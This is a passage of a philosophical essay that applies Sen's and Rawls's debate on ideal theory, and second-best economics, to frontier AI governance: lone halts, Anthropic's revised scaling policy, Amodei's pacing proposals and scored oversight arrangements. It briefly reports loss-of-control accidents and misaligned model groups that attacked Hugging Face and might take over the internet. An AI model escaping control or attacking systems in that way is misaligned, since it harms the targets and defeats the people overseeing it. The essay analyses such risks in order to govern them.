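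Sen's argument depends mostly on the premise about rival principles, which Rawls partly accepted. Valentini (2010), in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, points out that Rawls recognised in his later work several reasonable liberal conceptions of justice besides his own. In her view, Sen's argument gives philosophers reason to expect less success in justifying a very specific ideal, but not to stop thinking about what a just society is.

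That reply works better for Rawls than for a complete target regime for AI. Rawls offers a few general principles, which people can share while disagreeing about details. A complete regime consists largely of details, so it gives reasonable people more to disagree about. Two officials who agree that governments should prevent superintelligence may still disagree about whether to license development or halt it, who gets a veto, and whether 16 chips or 1,000 should trigger an inspection.

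### The argument from comparison

Sen's other argument grants that everyone has somehow agreed on the ideal, and holds that it would still not be much use:

1. People who want to reduce injustice have to rank the options in front of them, none of which is perfect.
2. Knowing which option is best of all is not enough to rank the others.
3. Knowing which option is best of all is not necessary to rank them either.
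4. So identifying the perfect society is neither sufficient nor necessary for the ranking people need.

Sen argues that knowing the ideal is not sufficient for ranking other options, because an option can be close to the ideal in many ways. In his example, someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains more red wine. Economists had proved a similar result about markets in 1956, called the theory of the second best.

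Sen thinks we can rank two societies without knowing what the ideal one would be, just as we make ordinary comparisons without one. Being told that the Mona Lisa is the perfect painting doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Someone comparing the heights of two mountains doesn't need to know that Everest is higher than both.

Analogies alone can't settle the matter, because some comparisons do depend on an ideal. The philosopher Jacob Barrett gives the example of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest. A judge who had never seen Chaplin could not rank the contestants. Sen has to show that comparing how just societies are is more like comparing heights, which requires no ideal.

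### Replies on Rawls's behalf

Valentini argues that Sen misdescribes Rawls, whose principles do not select one perfect set of institutions. In a society with racial prejudice, fair equality of opportunity may require affirmative action, while in a society without prejudice the same policy would violate it. The right institutions therefore depend on what they would do in a given society, which Sen accuses Rawls of neglecting. Her correction seems right, and it considerably weakens the "institutionalism" half of Sen's label for Rawls. But it doesn't help the drafter of a complete AI regime, because the drafter has specified the institutions.

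Valentini replies to the argument from comparison that Sen picks easy cases. Nobody needs a theory to see that a country is worse for arresting people arbitrarily. It is harder to say whether a country that arrests some citizens arbitrarily is more or less unjust than one where some citizens are destitute, or whether a country with the death penalty is worse than one that has abolished it but suffers many more serious crimes. People's intuitions differ on these questions, and Valentini argues that only general principles can bring order to those intuitions. Working out such principles gradually produces an account of what justice requires.

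Rawls's principles do settle some hard comparisons. Because the basic liberties come first, a society that violates them is more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal incomes are in the second. The principle about the worst-off is already comparative, since it ranks economies by how their poorest members do. But Valentini admits that Rawls's theory does not explain how to weigh violations of one basic liberty against violations of another.

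She also argues that justice might have an upper limit. A utilitarian can always ask for more happiness, but on other accounts a society could become fully just. If so, its members would want to know when they had reached that point.

Gledhill, in *In Defense of Transcendental Institutionalism*, accepts Sen's label and defends the approach it describes. He distinguishes two kinds of theory that Sen treats as one. A *transcendent* theory, such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen's, is an account of pure justice, independent of any facts about the world. A *transcendental* theory, in Immanuel Kant's sense, is an account of what people have to assume in making the judgements they already make. Gledhill thinks that the painting example is a good objection to Cohen but not to Rawls, who never claimed that people need knowledge of pure justice before they can judge anything.

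Gledhill responds to Sen's example of slavery by arguing that every comparison presupposes a common standard. A slave owner might accept that a fair society treats its members as equals but not count slaves as members. To show him that freedom is better than slavery, an abolitionist has to get him to include slaves in the comparison by appealing to an ideal of equality that the owner already professes. Gledhill concedes that abolition did not require a consensus on the perfect society.

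That concession narrows the dispute. Valentini and Gledhill show that hard comparisons need standards, and that people often find those standards by reflecting on ideals. But a standard such as "treat people as equals" is different from a description of a society that meets it perfectly. Sen's examples count against the need for that description. To establish that ideal theory has to come first, its defenders would have to show that the standard depends on the description.

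### Barrett's dilemma

Barrett, who counts himself a critic of ideal theory, examines whether that dependence could hold. He argues that for the ideal to work as Rawls wanted, comparisons of justice must take this form: society *x* is more just than society *y* if and only if *x* deviates less from the ideal. Such comparisons depend on how we measure deviation, and Barrett sees two possibilities.

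One way is to compare visible features, such as which institutions each society has, but this is misleading. Suppose that everyone in the ideal society obeys just rules. That society would not need to compensate victims of injustice, so a real society that abolished compensation would resemble the ideal more closely but be worse. Similarly, if MIRI's halt worked, there would be few dangerous new AI models for anyone to lose control of. A government that closed its emergency team for loss-of-control accidents would look a little more like a government under the halt, but would leave its citizens in greater danger.

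The other possibility is to measure deviation in whatever fundamentally matters, such as the amount of oppression or freedom. This avoids the error but makes the ideal redundant. Let *m*(*x*) be society *x*'s score on what matters, and let *M* be the ideal society's score. No society scores higher than the ideal, so the distance of *x* from the ideal is *M* − *m*(*x*). Society *x* is then closer to the ideal than *y* exactly when *M* − *m*(*x*) < *M* − *m*(*y*), which is equivalent to *m*(*x*) > *m*(*y*). The comparison does not depend on *M*, so anyone who could measure the distances could have compared the scores directly.

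The ideal is also redundant at an earlier stage. Philosophers presumably choose between rival pictures of the perfect society by asking which does best on values such as freedom and equality. If so, they can use those values to compare real societies without first choosing a perfect one.

Barrett allows that the ideal would matter if justice had a sweet spot, a middle amount of something from which deviations in either direction made a society worse, but he says he has never come across a plausible principle of this kind. People care about the amount of central power over AI because they want to avoid both accidents and tyranny. With too little, no one can stop a dangerous project, and with too much, whoever holds the power can abuse it. This looks at first like a sweet spot, but once an analyst scores each arrangement on those two harms, the best amount of power is the one with the lowest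 total, and no separate sweet-spot principle is needed.

The same objection applies to the earlier example of a benchmark, the independent body that tests every model before release. A public authority with access to models is better than a company's own auditor because the company doesn't pay the authority and can't dismiss it, and that reason would hold even if nobody had imagined the independent body.

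Barrett's dilemma leaves Rawls's defenders two uses for an ideal. It can test a principle, because a principle that picks out an appalling society as the best possible must be wrong. It can also serve as Valentini's upper limit, since *M* isn't needed for comparisons but is needed to tell whether any improvement remains. A government might similarly want to know whether its AI rules are good enough, and ranking them against last year's rules would not settle that. But "good enough" doesn't have to mean perfect, and dystopias and historical cases can test principles as well as an ideal can. People who worry about frontier AI already judge arrangements mostly by how far they are from catastrophe.

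### Ranking AI policies by expected harm

Sen's claim is easy to try out on AI accidents in which a developer loses control of a model during testing. The government could let each company decide when to disclose an accident, require a report to a public authority within a day, or require the report and also let the authority order the company to stop using the model. None of these options needs a new international body. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as the first law to require incident reports for frontier models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already recall medical devices, including those that use AI.

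Invented numbers illustrate how the ranking works. Suppose an accident does 100 units of harm if the company chooses when to disclose it, 60 if the authority hears within a day, and 40 if the authority can also halt the model. Paperwork for the reporting duty adds 1 unit of harm a year, and the power to halt raises that to 2, because officials sometimes halt a harmless model. If *p* is the chance of an accident in a given year, the expected annual harms under the three arrangements are 100*p*, 60*p* + 1 and 40*p* + 2.

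Reporting beats voluntary disclosure when *p* is above 2.5 per cent, and the power to halt beats reporting alone when *p* is above 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed accidents of roughly this kind in 2026, so *p* is surely above both thresholds. The ranking is also fairly robust. If *p* is 50 per cent, the power to halt stays ahead until abuse by officials, or something else, raises its yearly cost to 11 units. The answer depends on a good deal of evidence but doesn't require a picture of the perfect regime, so a member of ControlAI and a supporter of Trager's minimum standards could both accept it.

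Gledhill's point about common standards applies here, because measuring harm requires deciding whose harm counts. A legislature that counted only harm to its own citizens could get a different ranking from one that also counted harm to foreigners whose computers an escaped model attacks. Nobody could tell from the numbers that the foreigners had been left out.

Expected harm runs out when policies trade one kind of loss for another. Suppose Congress is choosing between a licence that restricts frontier training to a few vetted companies under close government control, and a rule that lets anyone train and publish models but makes them report accidents. Again with invented numbers, suppose everyone agrees on the risks:

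| | Chance of an attack that kills a million people | Expected deaths | Chance that a government uses its control of AI to stay in power for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| Open rule | 2% | 20,000 | 1% |

The licence prevents 10,000 expected deaths but adds 4 percentage points to the risk of permanent one-party rule, so the two rules break even if permanent one-party rule is as bad as 250,000 deaths (10,000 ÷ 0.04). People should prefer the open rule if they think it is worse than that, and the licence if they think it is less bad. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept the forecasts. Real cases are harder because the probabilities are also unknown.

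Valentini is right that people need a principle here, but ideal theory does not readily provide one. Rawls ranked basic liberties above income, whereas this choice is between liberty and life. He also counted protection from violence as a basic liberty, so two basic liberties conflict here, and Valentini admits that Rawls's theory leaves a gap in such cases.

A complete target regime contains an answer without giving a reason for it. MIRI's draft gives two governments great power to reduce the risk of extinction, so a legislator who ranked the two policies by their closeness to it would probably choose the licence, and would adopt the draft's assumption about how bad concentrated power is, perhaps without noticing. It would be better to argue about that assumption openly. People can narrow down the answer by Rawls's method of moving back and forth between principles and cases they feel sure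 about. Few people would accept permanent one-party rule to save a thousand lives, and many might accept it to prevent extinction. These cases set the ends of the range, but they may not show on which side of 250,000 the right answer lies.

### Scoring six arrangements

An attempt from 2026 to rank real arrangements by principle shows how far this can go. Rost, who works at the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, put the same six questions to six arrangements. He took the questions from political theory and from research on AI safety:

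- Legitimacy: do those in charge justify their decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept?
- Non-domination: can the people affected effectively contest decisions?
- Accountability: can an independent forum get information, demand explanations and impose consequences?
- Corrigibility: can someone outside correct, limit or halt the AI system?
- Resilience: does the arrangement keep working, at least partly, when something in it breaks?
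- Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the level where it works, with room for self-government?

He answered each question on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". The first row covers software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The IAEA is included because people often propose it as a model for AI. The last row covers frontier developers' safety promises.

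| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
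| IAEA nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

The reasons for the ratings are specific enough for others to dispute. The FDA is strong on accountability because it reviews evidence before sale, keeps a database of device failures and can recall products. The British institute fails on corrigibility because it has no legal power over developers. Rost notes that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025.

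He ordered the arrangements by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, and found more strain towards the powerful end, especially on legitimacy and non-domination. He treats this as a hypothesis because the most capable systems also have the youngest and weakest institutions, and six cases cannot show whether the strain comes from the gap in abilities or from the weak institutions. He says the pattern would not support even a hypothesis without the voluntary commitments. One analyst made all the ratings in early 2026, before the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models and the White House accord took effect. The accord's outside auditors might slightly improve accountability in the last row.

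The ratings produce a partial ranking if one arrangement counts as better only when it scores at least as well on every question and higher on at least one. Without the IAEA, which does not govern AI, there are ten pairs to compare, and this rule settles four. The FDA regime ranks above both the British institute and the voluntary commitments, and the sentencing and EU arrangements also rank above the voluntary commitments. Sentencing software ties with the EU's Act. The other five pairs stay open because each arrangement scores higher on at least one question and Rost assigns no weights. This fits Sen's view that people can confidently rule out some options while disagreeing about how to order the rest.

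One of the open pairs results from a scoring mistake. Rost scores the British institute below the voluntary commitments on corrigibility because he credits developers with being able to correct their own models. But developers that cooperate with the institute keep that ability and gain an outside tester, which can hardly make their models harder to correct. Rost's question is also about outside mechanisms, which the voluntary commitments lack, and he concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate the commitments as failing too. With that change, the British institute would be at least as good as the voluntary commitments on all six questions.

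Rost rates each arrangement directly on the six requirements, as Barrett's argument would lead one to expect, rather than describing a perfect institution for AI and measuring the distance to it. Ideal theory still contributed a principle, because the question about legitimacy comes from Rawls's idea that governments owe citizens reasons they could accept. This is the kind of help that Valentini claims ideal theory can give.

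An earlier version of the framework was closer to what Sen criticized. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) treats each of the six conditions as necessary, so a proposal that fails one is inadequate. He uses existing bodies such as central banks and courts as his baseline and admits that they do not meet all six perfectly. If a rating of "strained" counted as failing a condition, none of the six arrangements would pass, and the test would not distinguish the FDA's rules from a company's promises. For the later paper, Rost replaced the pass-or-fail test with the four-point scale because real institutions often meet a condition only partly.

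The IAEA row also shows why a plan shouldn't be judged by its resemblance to a good institution. Nuclear inspectors are rated "strong" on accountability because they can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. Tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost concludes that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form without what makes it work. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by having inspectors count chips, but they would still need to determine how a data centre was using its declared chips.

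The ratings also leave out how much is at stake. Sentencing software and the EU's AI Act receive the same marks on all six questions, although the software affects defendants in some American courts and the Act covers AI across the EU. An official deciding which to fix first would need an estimate of the harm each could allow, which Rost does not give.

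## Carrying out part of a regime when the rest is missing

The harm a measure prevents depends on which other measures are in place, so estimating each one's effect separately is not enough. A duty to report accidents does more good if someone can order a halt afterwards. A ban on training in one country may do harm if the work moves to a country with weaker rules. A complete plan describes measures that work together, but anyone who has to act before the regime exists can carry out only some of them, and can't assume that those will work well without the rest.

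### The theorem of the second best

Economists studied this problem in the 1950s. Their standard model of a market economy has an optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Certain conditions hold at the optimum, such as the price of each good being equal to the cost of making one more unit. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that an economy which breaks several of these conditions does not always improve when it meets one more of them. If something prevents an economy from meeting one condition, the best state it can reach will usually break others too. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an economy with two or more violations may gain nothing from removing one, and may even gain from adding another.

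A simplified version shows why. Suppose welfare *W* depends on two choices, *x* and *y*, and is highest at *x*\* and *y*\*. Something now fixes *x* at a different value, *x̄*. For small departures, the best remaining choice of *y* is approximately

*y* = *y*\* − (*W*ₓᵧ / *W*ᵧᵧ)(*x̄* − *x*\*)

Here *W*ₓᵧ measures how much a change in *x* alters the benefit of a little more *y*, and *W*ᵧᵧ measures how fast that benefit falls as *y* increases. If the two choices don't interact, *W*ₓᵧ is zero and the ideal value of *y* is still right. Otherwise the ideal value is wrong, and the error grows with the strength of the interaction.

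A polluting monopoly is a standard illustration. With invented numbers, suppose the buyer of the *Q*th unit values it at 100 − *Q*, and each unit costs 20 to make and does 40 of damage through pollution. Society gains from each unit until its value falls to 60, the sum of the production cost and the damage, so the ideal output is 40 units. A monopolist ignores the pollution but also restricts sales to keep its price up.

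| Arrangement | Units made | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 800 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | 0 |
| Monopoly with a tax of 40 per unit | 20 | 600 |
| Competition with a tax of 40 per unit | 40 | 800 |

An ideal market has both competition and the tax. The starting point has neither and does just as well, because the effects of the monopoly and the missing tax cancel out. Breaking up the monopoly without adding the tax would wipe out the whole benefit. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real market, but partial cancellation can be enough to make a single reform harmful.

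Philosophers apply the theorem to institutions, which also interact. Sen's point about red and white wine is an informal version. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from institutions to the abstract principles behind them. If that is right, a government can't avoid the problem by following a treaty's principles instead of its articles, because following one principle may be a mistake when nobody follows another.

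Some reforms do harm alone but not together, as in the monopoly example, while others are good separately but bad together. Some people worry that a generous welfare state and open borders would each make a country more just, but that the welfare state could not survive open borders. An AI example might be a rule that developers publish the weaknesses they find in their models, combined with a policy of releasing models openly. Publishing weaknesses helps outside researchers while the developer can still fix the model. Once anyone can download the model, attackers can use the same reports against copies the developer cannot fix.

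The theorem is hard to use because predicting interactions takes detailed knowledge. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses much of this work as filling imaginary boxes. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng was more constructive, arguing roughly that people who know too little to find the second best should follow the ideal rules one at a time, since departing from them in an unknown direction is as likely to hurt as to help. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) disputes this, holding that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context.

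Ng's reasoning requires ignorance about the direction of an effect. It might appeal to an AI company that has no idea how its rivals would respond if it stopped training, but the direction is partly known, because some customers, engineers and investors would go to the rivals. The company doesn't know how many would go, or how dangerous the result would be.

### A halt with and without limits on rivals

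Suppose the ideal regime for frontier AI has two parts: a careful developer halts its training (X), and verified limits bind its rivals (Y). The table shows the chance of a disaster over some fixed period, using invented numbers.

| | No limits on rivals | Verified limits on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer continues | 10% | 8% |
| Careful developer halts | 12% | 2% |

Doing both cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If a developer carried out only its own half of the ideal, the risk would rise to 12 per cent, even though the world would resemble the ideal more closely than before. Limits alone also reproduce half of the ideal, but they lower the risk to 8 per cent. Counting shared features therefore cannot show which option is safer. Alone, the developer's half adds 2 points and the limits remove 2, so if their effects added up, doing both would leave the risk at 10 per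 cent. The 8-point reduction comes from the interaction between them.

One possible explanation for the numbers is that the careful developer leads the field, so its models account for 6 of the original 10 points and its rivals' models for 4. If it halts while its rivals face no limits, they take over its customers, staff and chips and advance faster with weaker safeguards, and their share triples to 12 points. If limits exist, the rivals' share is 2 points whatever the careful developer does.

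Halting removes the developer's 6 points of risk, so halting alone makes things worse only if the rivals' share rises by more than 6 points. If their share rose from 4 points to 8, the total risk would fall from 10 per cent to 8. To judge whether halting alone would reduce the risk, the developer would need to know how much of its work the rivals could take over, which depends on factors such as their spare computing capacity and how many of its engineers would leave.

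The developer may also be unsure whether the limits will hold. If *q* is the chance that they will, halting changes the expected risk by 2(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 2 − 8*q* percentage points, so halting lowers the risk if *q* is above 25 per cent. More generally, the break-even chance is *h*/(*h* + *g*), where *h* is the harm of halting alone and *g* is the gain from halting under limits. The more harm a developer expects from halting alone, the stronger the evidence it should want that the limits will hold before it stops.

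Finally, the halt might help bring about the limits by shocking legislators or shaming competitors. If the limits would otherwise be impossible, halting lowers the expected risk only if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of producing them. That is a lot to expect from one company's halt, but perhaps not from a market leader's if it published its reasons.

### Was the ideal wrong, or the distance from it?

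Defenders of ideal theory can reply that the example misdescribes the ideal. The philosopher Ben Laurence compares a just society, which can deal with wrongdoing, to a body with a good immune system rather than one that never gets ill. A better ideal for AI might similarly include a rule for imperfect conditions, under which each developer halts when verified limits bind the others. A developer that carries on while its rivals are unrestricted would not break this rule, so halting alone would bring the world no closer to the ideal.

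This reply is sound but demands much more of the drafter. If a plan has five parts, each either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and a complete plan describes one of them. The drafter would have to say what each party should do in the others, or at least in the likely ones. MIRI's draft includes some preparatory work for governments, such as tracking chips, but its articles apply from the day the agreement takes effect, so they don't cover whether a company should obey the training limit a year earlier.

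A defender of the ideal could instead measure each option's distance from it by what matters, which here is risk. The halt under limits is then at distance zero, limits alone are 6 points away, the starting point is 8 and the lone halt is 10. That order is right, but comparing the risks directly gives the same order, so the ideal is redundant here, as it was in comparisons of justice.

### An earlier case in algorithmic fairness

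In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton found a similar mistake in research on the fairness of machine learning programs that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Researchers had proposed many statistical tests of fairness, most of which require some figure, such as the approval or error rate, to be the same for different groups, and had built algorithms that adjusted a program's decisions until it passed.

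Fazelpour and Lipton saw that this work followed the pattern of ideal theory. Researchers described how the numbers would look in a fair world, treated any departure from those numbers as a measure of unfairness, and changed the program to reduce it. Fazelpour and Lipton argued that this approach can lead to misguided interventions because it ignores how the disparity arose, who is responsible for addressing it, and how the intervention would affect people.

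Closing the gap can hurt the poorer group, as a loan example with invented numbers shows. A bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, whose members have fewer savings because lenders turned their parents away. To equalise the rates, the bank approves 20 more people from the poorer group. Each borrower who repays gains 1 unit of benefit, and each who defaults loses 2 through debt and a damaged credit record. If 6 of the 20 repay and 14 default, the group loses 22 units overall. The bank has copied the equal approval rates of a fair world without the equal savings that would make them harmless.

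Equal approval would help the poorer group if more than two thirds of the extra borrowers repaid. Grants or cheaper loans might raise repayment that far, but someone would have to pay for them, and it isn't obvious that the bank should. The statistical test can't be used to decide who should pay, which is why Fazelpour and Lipton emphasize responsibility so heavily.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that developers of language models have mostly stopped trying to specify perfect behaviour. Instead, they ask people which of two outputs is better and train the model towards the preferred one. He takes this as evidence that people can make steady improvements without an ideal. The evidence is decent for faults that a rater can see in an answer, but weaker for dangers that appear only when many models act together over days, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging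 Face.

### What a developer owes in the meantime

The risk table doesn't settle what the careful developer may do, since people can have duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results. A complete plan might help us judge what the developer may do. The simplest way to use one is to require that people's methods resemble their goal. On this view, a movement for democracy should govern itself democratically, and a company that supports licensing should not train any model it expects a licensing office would refuse.

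Methods don't always have to resemble the ideal they serve. Most people's ideal includes peace, but many of them would accept force against a tyrant. Those who think an ideal should limit the methods used to reach it usually respond that the methods must still respect the values behind it. But then the values set the limits and the ideal is again redundant. For frontier AI, the relevant value might be that nobody should expose strangers to grave danger without their agreement. A company can violate that value whether or not anyone has drafted a treaty.

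Rawls argued that people have a "natural duty of justice", which binds them whatever they have promised. It requires them to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that don't yet exist if they can do so without too much sacrifice. So an executive need not act as if a licensing office already existed, but should help to create one, for example by supporting a licensing law or paying for research on verification. Rawls was writing about persons, and philosophers could argue over whether a company has such duties, but its directors and employees certainly can.

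Rawls did not say how much cost is too much, and philosophers disagree about whether people have to do more when others do too little. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagined a relief fund that would have enough if every well-off person gave £5. Since most people give nothing, he argued that those who are willing to give should give much more. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argued that helping others is a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Murphy's view is harder to accept in some rescue cases. Suppose that two children are drowning, two adults could each save both, and one adult walks away. Few people think the other adult may save only one child.

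Murphy's limit would probably not require the careful developer to halt alone. Under a complete regime, a halt costs each company fairly little because its competitors stop too, but a company that halts alone could lose its business. Singer's principle would require more of the developer, but in the example a lone halt raises the risk. The developer should instead make larger sacrifices where they help, such as spending more than its share on safety research or accepting inspections that its rivals refuse.

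Singer and Murphy were discussing duties to help, but duties not to harm seem stricter. A factory that poisons a river can't excuse itself by saying that factories upstream do the same. If training a dangerous model is like poisoning the river, the conduct of rivals may be no excuse either. In the example, a developer that halts removes 6 points of risk that it causes itself, and its rivals then add 8. Someone who thinks people are responsible first for their own actions could still think the developer should halt.

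Both kinds of model threaten the same people, who would surely prefer a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 12 per cent chance. I think that preference is a better guide than the developer's wish to avoid responsibility for a disaster, provided that the estimates are honest. But the developer makes those estimates and earns money if they favour carrying on.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic faced a version of this choice in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the edition then in force, described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause, whatever its competitors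 did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped the commitment to pause, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. This case is the 12 per cent cell of the table. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

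The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that each developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state or the company's own chief executive, could use the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard alone.

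In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. In that case, Anthropic would delay until it matched their precautions.

The table uses the invented numbers to compare the expected risk of this approach with that of simpler ones, for different chances that limits will bind the rivals. It assumes that the developer can tell whether the limits bind them.

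| Developer's policy | 10% chance of limits | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 9.8% | 9.5% | 9% |
| Always halt | 11% | 9.5% | 7% |
| Halt only if limits bind the rivals | 9.2% | 8% | 6% |

The conditional policy does best in every column, which is the main argument for Anthropic's change. The change can also be defended as more honest. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report's judgment that the highest security standard for protecting models is "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until it met such a standard might have meant stopping indefinitely, and competitors and governments might have doubted that Anthropic would do it. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

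The change has costs. One is the loss of a binding rule that, by Anthropic's own account, made the company build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also says the old policy influenced its rivals, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within months. The published roadmap of goals that replaced the rule is not a hard commitment, though Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public.

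The table assumes that the developer's policy doesn't affect the chance of limits, but the comparison could change if the policy influences rivals. If the chance of limits is 10 per cent, always halting beats the conditional policy only if it raises that chance by more than 18 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one company, although a pledge to halt requires little of the company until something triggers it, and might have some influence before then.

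The conditions are also demanding. In the example, halting lowers the expected risk once the chance of limits passes 25 per cent, but Anthropic commits to delay only on "clear" or "strong" evidence. Requiring that much evidence makes sense if halting alone would do far more harm than halting jointly would do good, which Anthropic has not shown. The appendix also includes no commitment to delay when only some competitors are careful, which is probably the most common case.

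Anthropic also judges whether its own conditions hold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports. If a report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. All of them work for or oversee a company that loses money when it delays. And if every developer promised to match the others' precautions, each could wait for another to start.

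Second-best reasoning therefore supports a conditional pledge, but one stricter than Anthropic's, with a lower bar for evidence and an outside judge. The company has kept revising the text, but the July 2026 edition, version 3.4, still lists the appendix on competitors.

### Amodei's three steps

Seven months after the change, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which also sorts measures by who can carry them out. Amodei argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

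Amodei's first step is for each company to give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

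OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to adopt evaluators with similar access, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Neither response endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November evaluators had begun work with Anthropic, and the White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

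Embedded evaluators fit Rawls's duty well. A company that hosts them gives up some secrecy and convenience but keeps its place in the market, and it helps build the verification that a later regime would need. Hosting them also doesn't shift work to less careful rivals, as halting alone would. Evaluators also help solve the main practical problem with a conditional pledge, which is that a developer has to know what its competitors are doing. If evaluators at several companies could publish their findings, each company would have better evidence about whether to slow down.

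Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have the backing of a public authority with legal powers over the bank. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's voluntary commitment can report a breach but can't stop it, and the company could withdraw the access. Evaluators could even do harm if legislators mistook their presence for regulation and lost interest in a law. Amodei has not treated them as a substitute for regulation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that companies should set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", and in November he proposed legislation that would require evaluators and limit the speed of AI-driven AI research.

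Most of the benefit and most of the difficulty come from the later steps. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Evaluators cannot provide that time by themselves, because it depends on several companies accepting limits. Competitors who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law unless the government approves.

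The international step may also suffer from the kind of interaction the theorem describes. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Each policy could reduce risk, since the controls protect a lead that lets American companies slow down without falling behind, and cooperation could produce limits that bind both sides. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. The two governments still agreed to their AI dialogue the same month, so the controls did not prevent a first step, but verified limits would require much more trust.

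The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind all three steps in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic builds advanced models carefully and its example encourages other companies to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes them to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices at the "top" are still far from adequate. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

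If rivals move faster because they are chasing Anthropic, a halt by Anthropic would slow them down, though it would also send them customers and staff. In the invented example, the lone halt raises the total risk only because the rivals' share grows by more than 6 points, and it would grow by less if they had no leader to chase. The case for dropping the unconditional pledge therefore depends partly on how much of the rivals' speed comes from competing with Anthropic, and neither Anthropic nor Amodei has published an estimate of that.

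## Whether a distant regime should steer present choices

Amodei proposes steps without settling which regime they lead to. A government that followed him could back embedded evaluators, relax antitrust law and negotiate with Beijing before deciding whether it eventually wanted a halt, a licensing system or minimum standards. Waiting might be sensible, since the government would know more by then. The main reason to choose earlier is that a step taken now could rule out an option the government later wants.

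### The argument for a target

The argument that people need a long-term target runs:

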